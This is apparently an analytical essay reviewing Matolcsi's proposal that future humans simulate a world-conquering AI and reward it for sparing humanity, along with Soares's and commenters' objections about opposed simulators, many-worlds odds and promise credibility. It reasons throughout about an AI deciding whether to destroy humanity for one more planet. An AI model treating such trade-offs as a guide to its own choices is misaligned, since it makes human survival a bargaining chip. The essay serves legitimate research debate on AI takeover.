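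Now add opposed simulators, who pay the AI $b$ planets if it doesn't spare humanity. If $q$ is the probability that they are running it, sparing humanity is better when

$$10p > (1 - p - q) + bq.$$

The left-hand side is what the AI expects to get from sparing humanity. The right-hand side consists of the planet it would keep if its world is real and the payment it would get from the opposed simulators.

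| $p$ | $q$ | $b$ | Planets expected from sparing | Planets expected from not sparing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0.8 | spare |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 | 2 | 1.25 | spare |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 2.6 | don't spare |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 30 | 2 | 2.25 | don't spare |

With $p$ at 0.2 and both sides offering ten planets, the AI's choice changes when $q$ reaches about 0.133. Opposed simulators can therefore change the choice even if they are less common than friendly ones, because the AI already has a reason of its own to take the planet. If the two kinds are equally common, their offers cancel and the AI takes the planet, as it would have if nobody had simulated it, which is bad for humanity.

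It is hard to see what evidence could show that $q$ is 0.05 rather than 0.2. An AI that considers every value in that range reasonable faces something like what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, because sparing humanity is better for some of those values and worse for others.

### Outbidding the friendly simulators

A commenter objects that "two can play this game". An AI that conquers the universe could run simulations of its younger self, so that the younger AI would think it was probably in one of these simulations and could therefore do as it liked. Suppose humanity wins in one world out of 1,000 and runs a million simulations there. The AI wins in the other 999 worlds, so it needs to run only about 100,000 simulations in each to reduce humanity's share to 1 per cent of the total.

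Matolcsi answers that rewarding the simulated AIs takes more resources than running them. Simulations that give the AI nothing whatever it does don't change its choice, because they make friendly simulation and real life less likely in the same proportion. For example, if no opponents offer rewards, the AI might start with a 0.2 chance of friendly simulation and a 0.8 chance that its world is real. If simulations that give nothing reduce these chances to 0.02 and 0.08, the AI expects 0.2 planets from sparing humanity and 0.08 from not sparing it, so it still spares humanity.

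The conquering AI would therefore have to reward its simulated copies for not sparing humanity, and offer them more than humanity does. Matolcsi doubts that it would. Some people would give up far more than one planet to save one Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally gains nothing by giving up more than one planet to save another. Matolcsi gives much the same answer to another reader, who asks why a paperclip maker wouldn't run simulations that reward making paperclips. He suspects that few distant beings care about Earth in particular, because few have anything here they want to protect.

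This is the best reason in the discussion for expecting an imbalance, because it depends on what each side wants rather than on how many simulations it can run. However, more than a planet may be at stake. An AI that leaves people alive may be unable to use the Earth as a factory for its first spacecraft, and so may start expanding later. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach. An opposed simulator could then offer much more than a planet and still gain.

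He replies that a year's delay loses at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable resources, even if rival aliens are expanding towards us. He thinks people who fear for their families could well promise one part in ten million, which would restore the ratio of ten to one. The opposed simulators could raise their offers too, but he still expects humans to care more about this planet.

Matolcsi's argument is weaker when the AI wants only to survive. For that case he suggested a more demanding bargain, in which the AI hands power to a successor that shares human aims and the simulators guarantee its survival in return. But guaranteeing survival takes few resources, and anyone could offer it. Another participant argued that simulators would bid against one another for such an AI until influencing it took as many resources as the influence was worth. Matolcsi came to agree that this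 part of his proposal would probably fail.

### Soares's objections

In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Soares denied that the simulations do any work. An AI that wants paperclips will ask how many it can expect across all possible worlds, and the number of its copies doesn't enter into that directly. Suppose humanity survives in one world out of $X$, runs $m$ simulations there and pays $r$ planets to the AI in each. For every planet that the AI gives up in a world where humanity lost, it gains on average about

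$$\frac{mr}{X}$$

planets. With $X$ at 1,000, a million simulations that pay ten planets each bring it 10,000 planets. So does a single simulation that pays ten million. The inequality with $p$ gives the same verdict, because running fewer simulations lowers $p$ and raises the payment in each. Only the total payment matters.

Matolcsi accepted this for an ideally rational AI. He thought that the first AI to seize power might reason less well and give more weight to the chance that it was in a simulation. Dividing the reward among a million copies would take almost no resources and might persuade such an AI.

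Soares considered a different AI that cares about what its copies experience and counts every copy equally. He regarded simulating this AI as a threat, which a sensible agent would refuse to give in to, as it refuses blackmail. Matolcsi said he was offering a trade. Most possible goals would make an AI glad that the simulators had existed, and he would let even an uncooperative copy live on a server. Whether this is a threat depends on what would have happened to the copy otherwise. Without the simulators, it would not have existed.

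Soares also thought the survivors might have too little to trade. He relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the world keeps splitting into branches where chance events turn out differently. People may give humanity a 20 per cent chance of survival because they are ignorant, even though nearly all branches end the same way. If survival would have taken 75 more coincidences, each with even odds, $X$ is $2^{75}$, or about 4 × 10^22. The survivors would then struggle to get the losers a single star even if they traded away everything they had.

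Matolcsi answered that any civilisation roughly like ours could pay, not only those in branches that split off at the last moment. This includes a civilisation whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, and he didn't believe the odds were so poor from that point. Soares agreed that earlier branches would do better, but he thought their inhabitants would have many more lost worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

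The survivors also don't know what reward to offer, because one AI may want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and they don't know which kind killed their neighbours. Matolcsi proposes that each surviving civilisation pick one kind at random to simulate and reward. If there are 100 equally common kinds, each rules a hundredth of the lost worlds and is rewarded in a hundredth of the surviving ones, so the exchange is as good for it as if there were only one kind.

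Soares objected that the survivors would waste their payments on plausible AIs that don't exist in any branch. Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet on this, to be decided by judges, and Soares conceded while they were working out the terms. Among other things, he accepted that simulators could wait until living aliens nearby were about to launch such an AI, and use that one.

Soares kept his objection about rival offers. Another AI might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if this one turned its last planet into staples. Aliens might also want to buy humanity for their own purposes. He expected most such offers to come from traders other than simulators, and he thought whoever won would be more likely to give people a strange future than a pleasant one. He conceded that the share of aliens who would rescue humanity under some mutual agreement isn't vanishingly small.

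This objection also counts against simple cancellation, because the offers don't come in opposite pairs. Suppose the AI expects two planets' worth of value from sparing humanity, one and a half from making staples, and three from selling humanity to aliens. It sells humanity, because that offer is worth the most and the other two don't offset it. Adding more simulators with unrelated aims makes it harder to predict which demand the AI will follow, but doesn't make it likely that it will follow none.

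Matolcsi gives the number of possible simulators as one reason his scheme could fail. An AI might be so unsure what they want that it ignores them, or it might obey the simulators that seem most probable, which might not be friendly to humans. He thinks it unlikely that many other hypotheses about who the simulators are would be roughly as probable as a successful humanity.

### Motives and promises

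An agent can estimate who is simulating it by asking who would want to. Matolcsi argues that an AI on Earth should first consider Earth's own descendants, who might be humans or machines. He thinks the humans would have at least as much reason as the machines to simulate this moment, and probably more.

A commenter tests this with other animals. If AIs should be kind to humans in case humans are simulating them, perhaps people should be kind to crows in case the descendants of crows are simulating us. Matolcsi replies that no crow 50 million years ago feared losing to the primates and wished for a promise that would protect its family if it lost. Some people now do fear losing to AI, and a few of them may live to become the simulators. The difference is real, but it shows only that one group has a motive, and a modeller that nobody on Earth has thought of may have one too.

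Matolcsi says he wrote the post mainly to give a future AI evidence that people would carry out the scheme. The post would probably not help the AI tell a friendly simulation from an opposed one, because any simulator who wanted an accurate copy of this period would include it. But the AI would learn from it that civilisations like this one contain people who want to carry out the scheme, which makes friendly simulators more likely in general.

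How much more likely depends on whether people keep such promises. One commenter argues that nobody today can bind their future self, and compares the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he is ever rich. Matolcsi answers that a child who solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures would usually do it. The commenter isn't convinced, because people in a distant future may have much better uses for even a tiny share of their resources.

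Another participant thinks the doubt doesn't matter, because an AI that doesn't know whether people will pay will put the chance at one half and still take the deal. This is right if $p$ is 0.2 and there are no opposed simulators, since the expected payment of one planet is more than the 0.8 planets the AI expects to give up. But if $q$ is 0.05 and the opposed simulators are certain to pay ten planets, the AI should refuse. If it gives both sides a one-half chance of paying, the two choices are equally good.

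After reading the comments, Matolcsi weakened his promise. He agreed that nobody should make a direct commitment, because dealings with distant beings might expose people to blackmail in ways nobody yet understands. He now says that if humanity succeeds and he is alive, he will remember how frightening this period was and, unless a new objection turns up, will argue for the scheme and spend a significant part of his resources on it. This is more believable than an unconditional vow, but it gives the AI less reason to expect a reward.

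Opposed modellers can make promises too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that people or AIs might commit to simulating an AI that seeks reward, to influence what it does. A post making such a commitment takes very little effort to write, so a rival who wanted the AI to act differently could publish one as well. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog suggests looking at conduct, because a civilisation breaking its promises to early AIs is evidence that similar civilisations break theirs. By the same reasoning, promises that people have already kept at some sacrifice would give an AI better evidence than a promise about the distant future.

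Most modellers would also have little motive to reward confusion. A simulator who wants an agent to spare a planet or make paperclips needs the agent to work out what the simulator wants, and an agent that reasons badly is less likely to manage that. An enemy who wanted to disable the agent could have a reason to promise rewards for its mistakes, but might not deliver the rewards after succeeding.
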